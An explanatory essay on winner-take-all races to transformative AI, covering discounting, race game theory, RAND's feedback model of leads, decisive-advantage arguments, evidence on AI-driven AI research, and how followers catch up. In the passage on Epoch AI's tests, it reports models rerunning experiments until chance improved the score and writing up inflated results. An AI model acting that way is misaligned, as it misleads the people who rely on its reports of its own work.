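# Winner-take-all races to transformative technology and their effect on cooperation

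## What losing a technology race usually costs, and what a permanent loss would add

In a technology race, companies or states compete to be the first to build something new. The race is winner-take-all when the first to succeed gains nearly all the value. Economists developed this idea for ordinary markets, and people now apply it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thought on most or all economic and military tasks. AGI would be a transformative technology, one that changes the economy and the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did. Whoever comes second might therefore lose far more than in any of the markets the economists had in mind.

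Losing might also be only a setback, since losers of technology races often copy the winner or win the next race. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, treats whether an early lead limits or reinforces itself as a central question of AGI strategy.

Suppose two developers agree not to release powerful models until they have tested them, and one cheats. If the cheater's lead fades, the honest developer loses a year or two of sales and can stop complying until the cheater complies again. If the lead is permanent, the honest developer has no way to retaliate. How much restraint a developer will promise therefore depends on how bad it expects second place to be and how long it expects to stay there.

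### Concentration, duration and exclusion

The phrase "winner take all" combines three distinct claims. Almost all of the reward may go to whoever comes first (concentration). The winner may keep that reward for a long time (duration). The losers may be unable to compete in later rounds (exclusion). A football cup has only concentration, because one team wins it and every team can compete for it again the next season.

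Earnings are often concentrated at the top. In a 1981 paper on superstars, the Chicago economist Sherwin Rosen observed that first-rank performers earn far more than second-rank ones, even where most customers could hardly tell them apart. The Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* gives the example of the rock band U2, which earned $69 million in a year when Aerosmith earned $25 million. Earning much less than U2 did not stop Aerosmith from touring again.

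The economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook defined a winner-take-all market as one where, as Frank (2007) put it to the US Congress in *Falling Behind*, "small differences in performance often translate into enormous differences in economic reward". Pay in such a market depends on rank. A worker on piece rates who assembles 101 widgets earns one per cent more than a colleague who assembles 100, whereas the maker of the tax program TurboTax earned enormously more than its nearest rival for a product that may have been only slightly better. The lesser programs soon disappeared, but their developers remained free to write something else.

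Lasting losses are less common. W. Brian Arthur's *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business* (1996) explains how they arise, using the example of Microsoft's operating system DOS, which took over the personal computer. Each new user gave software firms another reason to write for DOS, and each new program gave the next buyer another reason to choose it. Eventually switching was not worthwhile for users, although computer professionals derided DOS. Production costs also favored the leader, since the first disk of Windows, Microsoft's later system, cost $50 million to produce and each further disk cost $3. Arthur reckons that a newcomer often has to be two or three times better in some respect to displace such a rival.

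Speed alone does not explain this outcome, since an older system, CP/M, reached the market first and was well established by 1979, but still lost. Prodigy, the first company into online services, had also fallen behind its rivals by 1996. Chance may decide such contests. In the model in Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, small random events early on can steer a whole economy towards one technology, and not necessarily the better one. Arthur also expects lock-in to end, because technology "comes in waves" and a lock-in lasts only as long as its wave. A company that loses in one wave can therefore compete in a later one. Apple's Macintosh held about 8 per cent of the personal computer business in 1996, and Apple went on to make the iPhone.

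Patent races seem the clearest case of winner-take-all, in that the law gives the prize to one side, but a patent covers only one invention and eventually expires. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for the telephone on the same day. Bell got the patent and a successful company, and few people remember Gray, as IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020) recounts. A firm that is behind may also be able to block the patent. *Publish or Perish*, a law article critical of the race model, points out that a firm can publish its research findings to prevent a competitor from getting one. The nearest thing to exclusion in these races is discouragement. In the model of *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower whose chances are almost as good as the leader's will still not compete unless it can jump ahead, but a follower that gives up on one invention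 can enter the race for another.

The AI industry has so far behaved like these markets, in that being first with a hugely popular product did not keep a follower out. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had a large early lead in revenue over Anthropic, the maker of Claude, but Anthropic's sales passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time*, 2026). According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI had tripled its revenue in a year and stood at a little over $40 billion. However, this is evidence about selling AI models to customers, and it can't settle what would happen if one side had a system that did most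 of the world's research.

The case for exclusion has to rest on the possibility of a permanent loss. Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead large enough for complete domination of the world, and Sytsma's "decisive economic advantage" is a lead that widens by itself faster than followers can respond. Sytsma contrasts the latter with an ordinary first-mover advantage, which is temporary, and writes that falling behind a rival with a decisive economic advantage becomes "essentially permanent". Whether AI would produce either kind of lead is an open question, and judging by the history of markets, the starting probability is low.

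### The price of "for ever"

To judge how much worse a permanent loss is than a temporary one, we need to compare losses at different dates. Economists do this by discounting, which means giving less weight to a loss the further away it is. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a loss one year away counts for about 0.95 (the discount factor) of the same loss today, and a loss five years away counts for about 0.78.

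Suppose the loser of a race forgoes 1 unit a year, spread evenly over the year, for *T* years. At a discount rate of *r*, the present value of that loss is (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / *r*. With *r* = 0.05 and *T* = 5, this is about 4.4 units. If the loss never ends, the exponential term falls to zero and the present value is 1/*r*, or 20 units, which is about four and a half times as large.

| Discount rate | Lost for 5 years | Lost for 20 years | Lost for ever |
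|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 4.8 | 16.5 | 50 |
| 5 per cent | 4.4 | 12.6 | 20 |
| 10 per cent | 3.9 | 8.6 | 10 |

How much worse a permanent loss is than a temporary one depends heavily on the loser's patience. A company that discounts future losses at 10 per cent a year should consider a permanent loss only about two and a half times as bad as a five-year one. A government that discounts at 2 per cent should consider it more than ten times as bad.

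The prospect of a permanent loss can affect a side even if it isn't convinced that the loss would be permanent. At a 5 per cent discount rate, a side that thinks a lead will probably last five years, but sees a one-in-ten chance that it will last forever, faces an expected cost of 6.0 instead of 4.4. If that chance rises to about 28 per cent, the expected cost is double the original 4.4.

Duration alone, however, adds a limited amount. In the middle column, a loss lasting twenty years, roughly the life of a patent, already costs more than 60 per cent as much as a perpetual one. The figure rises far beyond 20 if the gap keeps growing. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a yearly loss that starts at 1 and grows by 3 per cent a year costs 1/(0.05 − 0.03), or 50, today. If the loss grows as fast as the discount rate, the sum has no limit. The worst case therefore requires both a lasting loss and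 a follower that is shut out and cannot stop the gap from widening.

### What a company loses and what a state loses

These sums assume that the loser is a single party that survives and keeps bearing its losses, which describes a company poorly. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) describes the danger of falling behind in AI as permanent displacement from the market for a firm, and as strategic vulnerability for a nation. The firm's loss may be permanent, but nearly everybody in it can survive that loss. When a company goes bankrupt, its shareholders lose only what they put in, and some of them will also own shares in the winner. Its engineers find jobs with rivals, its creditors sell the data centres, and its founders can start again under the same laws as before.

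States have no guaranteed limit on what they can lose. Scholars of international relations call the present system anarchic because no authority stands above states. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), a state with a decisive advantage through superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could turn that anarchy into a hierarchy. A subordinated state might keep its territory and people, and might even grow richer if the leader were generous, but it would lose the power to refuse the leader's demands. A discounted sum of money does not capture that loss very well, since the state could use the money only as far as the leader allowed.

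American politicians already talk about the race in these terms. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 proposal for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. They also report sceptics' view that espionage would make any advantage short-lived. Even if the sceptics are right, fear of losing the race can still drive policy.

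A company's loss is easy to confuse with a country's, because companies build the technology and their leaders often argue from what the country stands to lose. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". But the United States does not fall behind another country when one American developer overtakes another. The risk of national subordination is therefore, at most, a reason to race against a foreign rival, and it gives a company little reason to cut corners to beat a domestic one.

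### Two games and a repeated one

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its basic concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium is stable, but it need not be good for anyone.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a bad equilibrium. The police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. In the assurance game, or stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers the stag if the other can be trusted to join in, and the rabbit if not. This game has two equilibria. Neither hunter wants to cheat a partner who turns up, so the difficulty is trusting that the other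 will turn up.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows that a race to AGI can be either game. In its model, two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline speed (pacing) and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk (racing). The country that gets AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of getting AGI first. If only one races, the country that paces has a chance *x*, which is below one half. If at least one country races, both lose *c*, which represents the added danger of catastrophe.

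If a country's rival is pacing, racing raises the country's chance of being first from ½ to 1 − *x*, a gain worth (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but it also brings on the cost *c*. If the gain exceeds *c*, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is smaller than *c*, mutual pacing is an equilibrium too, and the game is an assurance game. Mutual racing is an equilibrium in both cases, because once the rival races, the danger is there anyway and pacing only lowers the country's chance of winning.

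The prize is the difference *A* − *B*, and the length of the loss matters because it changes this difference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that arriving first is worth 24, *x* is a quarter and *c* is 3. As in the sums above, the loser then ends up behind the winner by 4.4 if the loss lasts five years and by 20 if it is permanent.

| One country's expected payoff | Loss lasts five years | Loss lasts for ever |
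|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 21.8 | 14 |
| It races, the rival paces | 19.9 | 16 |
| Both race | 18.8 | 11 |
| It paces, the rival races | 17.7 | 6 |

In the five-year column, a country that trusts its rival to pace does best by pacing too (21.8 against 19.9). In the permanent-loss column, it does best by racing (16 against 14), and if both countries reason this way, each gets 11 instead of 14. The danger is the same in both columns, and only the length of the loss differs. Making the loss permanent turns a problem of trust into one where each country gains by racing even if it trusts its rival to pace. With these odds, this change occurs for any shared cost between 1.1 and 5. If the shared cost is smaller, both race even for a five-year lead, and if it is larger, mutual pacing holds even when the loss is permanent.

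Writers disagree about which game describes the real race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", their name for the assurance case. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* agrees, provided that the parties consider catastrophe likely enough. The dispute is mostly about the size of *c*.

All this assumes that the parties choose only once. When they meet repeatedly, cooperation can survive even in a prisoner's dilemma, because a side that cheats today can expect its partner to stop cooperating tomorrow. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. It requires that players care enough about the future (a discount factor close enough to 1) and that they not know which round is the last. If they do know, nobody has a reason to cooperate in that round, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the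 first. Abraham and colleagues note that the standard repeated game leaves out a critical feature of AGI, which is that its development is a one-time event that ends the game.

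## How a lead in AI could grow by itself

Abraham and colleagues treat the arrival of AGI as the end of the game, which assumes that whoever gets there first stays ahead. Three feedback loops could keep the leader ahead, and each could widen the lead without the leader doing anything to its rivals.

A lead in AI could grow through three feedback loops, which involve research, use and income. First, if AI does much of the work of improving AI, the developer with the best system can also improve it fastest. An intelligence explosion is the extreme case of this loop. Second, a developer whose AI does more of the economy's work sees more of the AI's mistakes and gathers more data. This helps the developer build a better AI, which more people then want to use. Third, a richer country can buy more chips and power stations, run more copies of its AI and become richer still.

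Imitation counteracts all three loops, so the lead grows only if the loops widen it faster than imitation narrows it. Sytsma's RAND model expresses this relationship in equations.

### The RAND model

The model contains two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them. Δ*x* is the gap in technology (how good each side's AI is), Δ*z* is the gap in deployment (how much work the AI does in each economy), and Δ*h* is the gap in hardware. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 therefore means parity, a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and a gap of 4.6 means that it has a hundred times as much. The gaps change each year as follows:

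dΔ*x*/d*t* = φ + λx·Δ*x* + β·min(Δ*z*, Δ*h*)

dΔ*z*/d*t* = ξ + ρ·Δ*x* + λz·Δ*z* − τ·max(Δ*z* − Δ*h*, 0)

dΔ*h*/d*t* = ψ + μ·Δ*y* + λh·Δ*h*

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | Self-feedback of the technology gap: negative if copying shrinks it, positive if better AI speeds up AI research | −0.30 to 0.50 |
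| λz | Self-feedback of the deployment gap, which shrinks as the follower adopts AI too | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Self-feedback of the hardware gap, which shrinks as the follower builds | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves the AI | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI widens its use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income turns into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

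The gap in income per person, Δ*y*, equals αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δ*x* + Δ*z*), where κ is ordinary capital such as factories and α, capital's share of income, is 0.3. If investment responds quickly to productivity and hardware is plentiful, the gap simplifies to Δ*x* + Δ*z*. The model assumes that AI can completely replace human workers and one AI worker does as much as one to sixteen people.

Suppose first that the head start is over, so that φ, ξ and ψ are zero, and that hardware is plentiful. The min term is then just Δ*z* and the τ term disappears. The gaps close if two conditions hold:

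λx + λz < 0 and λx·λz > β·ρ

The first condition requires that the two self-feedbacks together shrink the gaps. To see where the second comes from, suppose that both self-feedbacks are negative and the technology gap is briefly fixed. The deployment gap then settles where the push from better technology, ρΔ*x*, equals the fading, |λz|Δ*z*, so Δ*z* is ρ/|λz| times Δ*x*. A deployment gap of that size widens the technology gap by βρ/|λz| times Δ*x* a year, while copying narrows it by |λx| times Δ*x*. The technology gap therefore shrinks if |λx| is larger than βρ/|λz|, which is the second condition.

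A lead can therefore grow even if the technology leaks to followers. If better AI quickly leads to wider use, which in turn quickly improves the AI, followers are always copying technology that the leader has already improved. But if λx is positive, the second condition fails regardless of the other values, because λz is always negative, which makes the product on the left negative.

Sytsma invents sets of values to represent different views of AI. In the "scaling wall", progress stalls and advantages fade fast. Both self-feedbacks are −0.25, so their product is 0.0625. This is larger than the product of β (0.05) and ρ (0.1), which is 0.005, so the gap closes. In the "development flywheel", advantages fade nearly as fast, with self-feedbacks of −0.2 and a product of 0.04. But β and ρ are both 0.9, so their product is 0.81 and the gap widens.

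When hardware is scarce, it limits how much AI the leader can run, and the loop passes through income instead. If capital adjusts quickly, the second condition becomes λx(λh + μ) > βμ. In the flywheel case, λh is −0.2 and μ is 0.1, so the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.09. The condition fails and the gap still widens, though more slowly. The table adds a third case, the "stable gap", and gives the long-run speed, derived from the equations, at which the logarithmic gap grows or shrinks.

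| Case | λx·λz | β·ρ | Hardware plentiful | Hardware short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.0625 | 0.005 | Halves every 3.9 years | Halves every 3.1 years |
| Stable gap | 0.0225 | 0.08 | Doubles every 5.2 years | Halves every 32 years |
| Development flywheel | 0.04 | 0.81 | Doubles every year | Doubles every 4.5 years |

With the "stable gap" values, a shortage of hardware causes a gap that would have widened to close instead. But the gap takes 32 years to halve, which is a long time for a company or a government, so a lead can still matter while it shrinks.

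The widening cases are more extreme than they look because the gaps are logarithms. When a logarithmic gap doubles, the ratio it represents is squared. At the flywheel's full speed, a leader 1.3 times ahead would be 1.7 times ahead after a year, 2.9 times after two, 8 times after three and 67 times after four. In the equations, only a shortage of hardware would slow this down.

### What the simulations found

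Nobody knows the right values for these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges in the first table and ran the model 4,000 times. The runs covered head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, with capital that adjusted either quickly or slowly. Depending on the combination, 20 to 24 per cent of runs converged, meaning the leader's advantage would die away. Between 39 and 62 per cent reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years, which requires the leader's economy to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. The remaining runs diverged more slowly.

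A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more likely, but it barely changed the share of runs that converged. This follows from the equations, in which the head start sets the size of the gap and the feedbacks determine whether it grows. Slow investment delayed the gap but did not close it.

About 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap had a positive λx, which represents self-reinforcing AI research. These runs took about ten years on average. Nearly all the others depended on the leader reinvesting its income in hardware. Only two runs reached the gap through the development flywheel alone, because growing deployment usually runs short of hardware first. In a shorter account of the model, Sytsma observes that a follower who closes the gap in AI capability may still be behind in deployment and infrastructure. That is plausible, but in these simulations such gaps rarely became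 enormous by themselves.

These shares depend mostly on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they should not be read as probabilities. Sytsma sampled λx evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five draws in eight were positive, and every positive draw diverges. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should therefore have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those, or roughly 78 per cent, reached a hundredfold gap. Among the other 1,500 or so, only 82 did, or about 5 per cent. A reader who gives self-reinforcing research a one-in-ten chance, and accepts everything else in the model, would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 per cent, compared with the 51 per cent of all runs that reached it.

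The top of that range has a weak basis. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software improves as if computing power doubled every six months, a rise of 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. Sytsma then supposes that automated research would quadruple this rate for the leader alone, adding 4.2 a year. Half of the extra progress is assumed to affect the quality of technology, and the leader is assumed to keep a quarter of that half after rivals copy the rest, which gives 0.53, rounded to 0.5. The figure of a quarter is little more than a guess. The calculation also gives a fixed yearly rise in the gap, whereas λx multiplies the existing gap. The two agree only when Δ*x* is 1, which means the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. Above that, the leader pulls away faster in the model than the calculation supports.

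Sytsma acknowledges that there is no historical evidence for β and ρ, so their ranges run from no effect to a very strong one. The estimate for λz is better founded because it is based partly on smartphones, which spread from 10 to 50 per cent of people in about four years.

Two more features of the model make dominance look more common than it may be. In the divergent runs that stayed below a hundredfold gap, between 16 and 38 per cent of the total, the leader ended only 1.3 times as rich as the follower on average. Few people would call a 30 per cent lead after 20 years decisive. Catch-up in the model also never gets stronger as the gap grows, although a follower that is far behind has more to copy and more reason to copy it. Sytsma notes that a catch-up force that grew with the gap would make divergence rarer and would turn unlimited gaps into very large but finite ones.

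Sytsma also tested whether either of two policies could still save a follower once the leader's income was five times the follower's. The stronger policy, "full-stack denial", tightly controls the leader's supply of advanced chips and limits how fast it can build infrastructure. The weaker one, "ecosystem containment", restricts the leader's sales in other countries. The figures below are for the most forceful version of each.

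| Policy, begun at a fivefold gap | Hundredfold gap avoided, self-reinforcing research | Hundredfold gap avoided, other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5 per cent | 92.8 per cent |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8 per cent | 19.3 per cent |

When the follower acted earlier, strong denial avoided the hundredfold gap in about a quarter of the runs with self-reinforcing research. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. But the test assumes weak policies, since even the strongest denial lowers λx by only 0.06. The positive draws for λx average about 0.25, so research keeps reinforcing itself in most of those runs. Giving the follower the same research AI as the leader might do far more, but the test does not include such a policy. The encouraging figure of 92.8 per cent also comes from only about 80 runs.

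The model shows that a leader can pull away without an intelligence explosion, and that whether it does depends on the speed of several measurable processes. It does not show that a leader is likely to pull away. Sytsma also writes that a decisive economic advantage may not be permanent, because the feedbacks can change.

### Can gradual progress produce a decisive lead?

People had often argued that a decisive strategic advantage would require a sudden jump in capability by a single project, and that such jumps are rare. Kokotajlo (2019) replied in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that gradual progress could be enough if it was fast. "Soft takeoff" means something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed.

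The argument is an analogy with history. For much of the past, a 30-year lead in technology probably did not let one power dominate the rest, but during and after the Industrial Revolution it probably did. Faster progress therefore seems to shorten the lead needed to dominate. If progress becomes another 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should be enough. Companies often have leads that long today, so one of them might only need to keep its lead for a few years.

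In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew the last step of his original argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a leader has 300 secret ideas and its follower gains 100 ideas a year, the follower needs three years to catch up. If everybody instead gains 1,000 ideas a year, mostly from published discoveries, the same 300 secrets give the leader a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secrets, which it would have to accumulate while its rivals were also getting most of the new ideas.

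The review compares competing AI projects to two identical cars speeding up as they join a motorway. If the second car enters three seconds after the first, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Published research is like a strong wind that pushes both cars forward, adding a little to the distance but greatly cutting the gap in seconds. The lead in time stays constant when everyone keeps all their ideas secret and shrinks when ideas are mostly public.

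A decisive lead is still possible if this objection is right, but it depends on who owns the progress rather than how fast it happens. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. The 30 per cent figure is a guess. One commenter asked whether the ability to dominate might itself depend on the lead in ideas. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and called the original model "a bit janky".

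### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson examines a similar question through economic growth in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025). Countries' economies have recently grown roughly exponentially. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both grow by the same percentage, the ratio stays the same.

AGI could let a country use its output to make more workers, in the form of AI systems and robots, who would in turn produce more output. The growth rate would then rise with the size of the economy. Davidson illustrates this with the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* is the strength of the feedback. Suppose that two isolated countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, and that *k* is 0.01 a year. After 25 years their outputs are 4 and 1.33, a ratio of three to one.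 After 40 years they are 10 and 1.67, a ratio of six to one. The larger country extends its lead only because it started larger, without better technology or policy. The formula gives it infinite output at year 50, so the formula can describe growth only until physical limits intervene.

However, if the other countries trade with one another, they form a single larger economy, which would outgrow a leader with less than half of world output. The United States produces about a quarter. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could raise that share to about 70 per cent if the United States repeated Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution. Davidson adds that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

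No country makes everything it needs. A leader that suddenly stopped trading would have to recreate parts of the supply chain for chips, for example. In Davidson's illustration, ending trade cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level, so the leader's share stays the same. A government might accept that loss if its economy could then double every year, and merely threatening to stop trading might win it a favourable trade deal.

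Davidson is more worried by copying. Suppose American companies have the best AI and compete to sell it abroad. A German manufacturer rents the AI, and its workers use the AI's instructions to build better robots in their existing factories. Those robots can then build the next generation of machines in Germany, and competition between the American sellers may leave most of the profit there too. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

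A reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong argues that secrecy would become easier once AI did the research. Human researchers wouldn't know the important secrets, so they couldn't leak them, and a human spy couldn't join a team of AIs. This may be right about theft, but it doesn't address the German example, in which the leader's companies sell the technology openly.

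Even a country that had outgrown the others would not necessarily stay ahead. According to Forethought, the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and the others would catch up. The lead would become permanent only if the leader used it to take resources that nobody could win back. Davidson's main example is space, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 per cent of world output might claim 90 per cent of the solar system or more, and would then keep its advantage after everyone had the same technology. This argument is very speculative, but unlike the RAND model, it includes a specific step that would make a long lead permanent.

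Davidson thinks it unlikely, but not absurd, that a single company could do the same. A company with a monopoly on the best AI would also need most of the world's machines and buildings, worth about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion of capital that doubled every month, it would pass that figure in nine months. Davidson first estimated that soon after AGI such capital would double about once a year, which is far too slow, but later added that faster doubling looked more plausible after an intelligence explosion in software. The company would also need the government not to intervene throughout this growth.

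### Does AI speed up AI research yet?

The RAND model's results depend mostly on self-reinforcing research, so evidence on how much research AI can do matters more than any other number in the model. AI has taken over a large part of the engineering. By May 2026, most people at leading AI companies wrote code entirely through AI systems, according to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). But faster programming does not necessarily lead to good research ideas sooner.

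In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI on whole research projects. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then asked the papers' original authors to review the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of AI usage, and further computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

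The agents started with sensible ideas but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half the budget for AI usage unspent. When automated reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents added caveats instead of designing better experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways on one of the questions. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them, but the defects were serious enough that a preference for human work is unlikely to explain the scores.

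Epoch AI found a similar weakness in a task with a measurable answer. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the published method, and each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips. Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15 per cent after Epoch allowed for its slower training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. Two newer models still did not match the published method, although their training data probably included it, so the difficulty lay in carrying out a good idea as well as in having one.

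More recent tests show the same divide. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The models kept improving exponentially on some tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026) but remained weaker on work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, for instance, its staff found none of the designs useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) likewise found that none of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

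AI can speed up research a good deal without being able to do all of it. METR spent time inside Anthropic and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

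These results are compatible. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan, two members of the Kirgis team, invoke Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how the slowest part of a job limits the whole. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole job goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Research as a whole therefore goes only about twice as fast if AI does half the work a hundred times as fast, and about nine times as fast if it does nine tenths of the work at that speed. One might expect a twofold acceleration from AI that has nearly taken over the engineering but still lacks judgment.

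What happens next depends on whether AI can take over the remaining part. Mowshowitz writes that a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that progress on easily checked tasks will lead to explosive progress. They add that even if AI acquires the judgment it now lacks, there may be other bottlenecks, such as computing power or experiments in the physical world. The evidence is not strong enough to settle this. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI argue that the debate about an intelligence explosion relies on weaker data than most people realise, and they recommend experiments to get better data. METR's finding is the most direct so far, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions.

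Even a large acceleration would not by itself widen a lead, because followers might get it too. If only the leader had a twofold speed-up, Sytsma's calculation for the top of the range would give a λx of about 0.17 instead of 0.5, and the gap would still grow. But the calculation assumes that followers have no comparable AI, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both have capable research models and sell them. A follower that can rent such a model gets much of the same speed-up. A leader could avoid this by keeping its best models and methods to itself. Anthropic explained its redactions to METR as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

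## How followers catch up

Secrecy of this kind is hard to maintain. A follower can read published papers, hire the leader's staff, train on the outputs of the leader's model, steal the leader's files, or download a publicly released model. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. The RAND model combines all these channels in the terms that shrink the gaps between leader and followers, so it doesn't show which channels a leader could close.

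### Papers, people and proof that it works

Published research helps both followers and leaders. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. A leader can stop publishing its own research, but it can't stop others from publishing, and it benefits from their papers too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that developers with a lot of computing power can copy developers with little, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its methods for using less.

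People who change employers bring knowledge that published papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and five years later Anthropic's sales passed OpenAI's. Researchers have also moved from OpenAI to Mistral, a smaller French developer. But researchers also move to the leaders, which pay more. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. High pay can keep staff from leaving for a poorer rival, but does little to stop them from joining one that can match it.

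Knowing that something is possible also helps followers, because they can put all their effort into one approach without fearing that it leads nowhere. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect. Its best example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built a rival, RoseTTAFold, knowing only the outline of AlphaFold's design. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the computing power.

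In September 2024, OpenAI presented o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Similarly, several other developers had their own within months. DeepSeek's version, R1, came out in January 2025 and may have needed only a tenth of o1's computing power, although the figure for o1 is a guess. A leader could close this channel only by hiding the achievement itself, which it can hardly do while selling it.

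A follower that knows what to build still has to build it. Epoch AI notes that even a developer that completely understood a new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) also use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they can't copy everything they need.

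### Training on a rival's answers

In distillation, a follower sends many questions to a stronger model, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, gives an early example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. They paid for each answer once and could reuse it as often as they liked.

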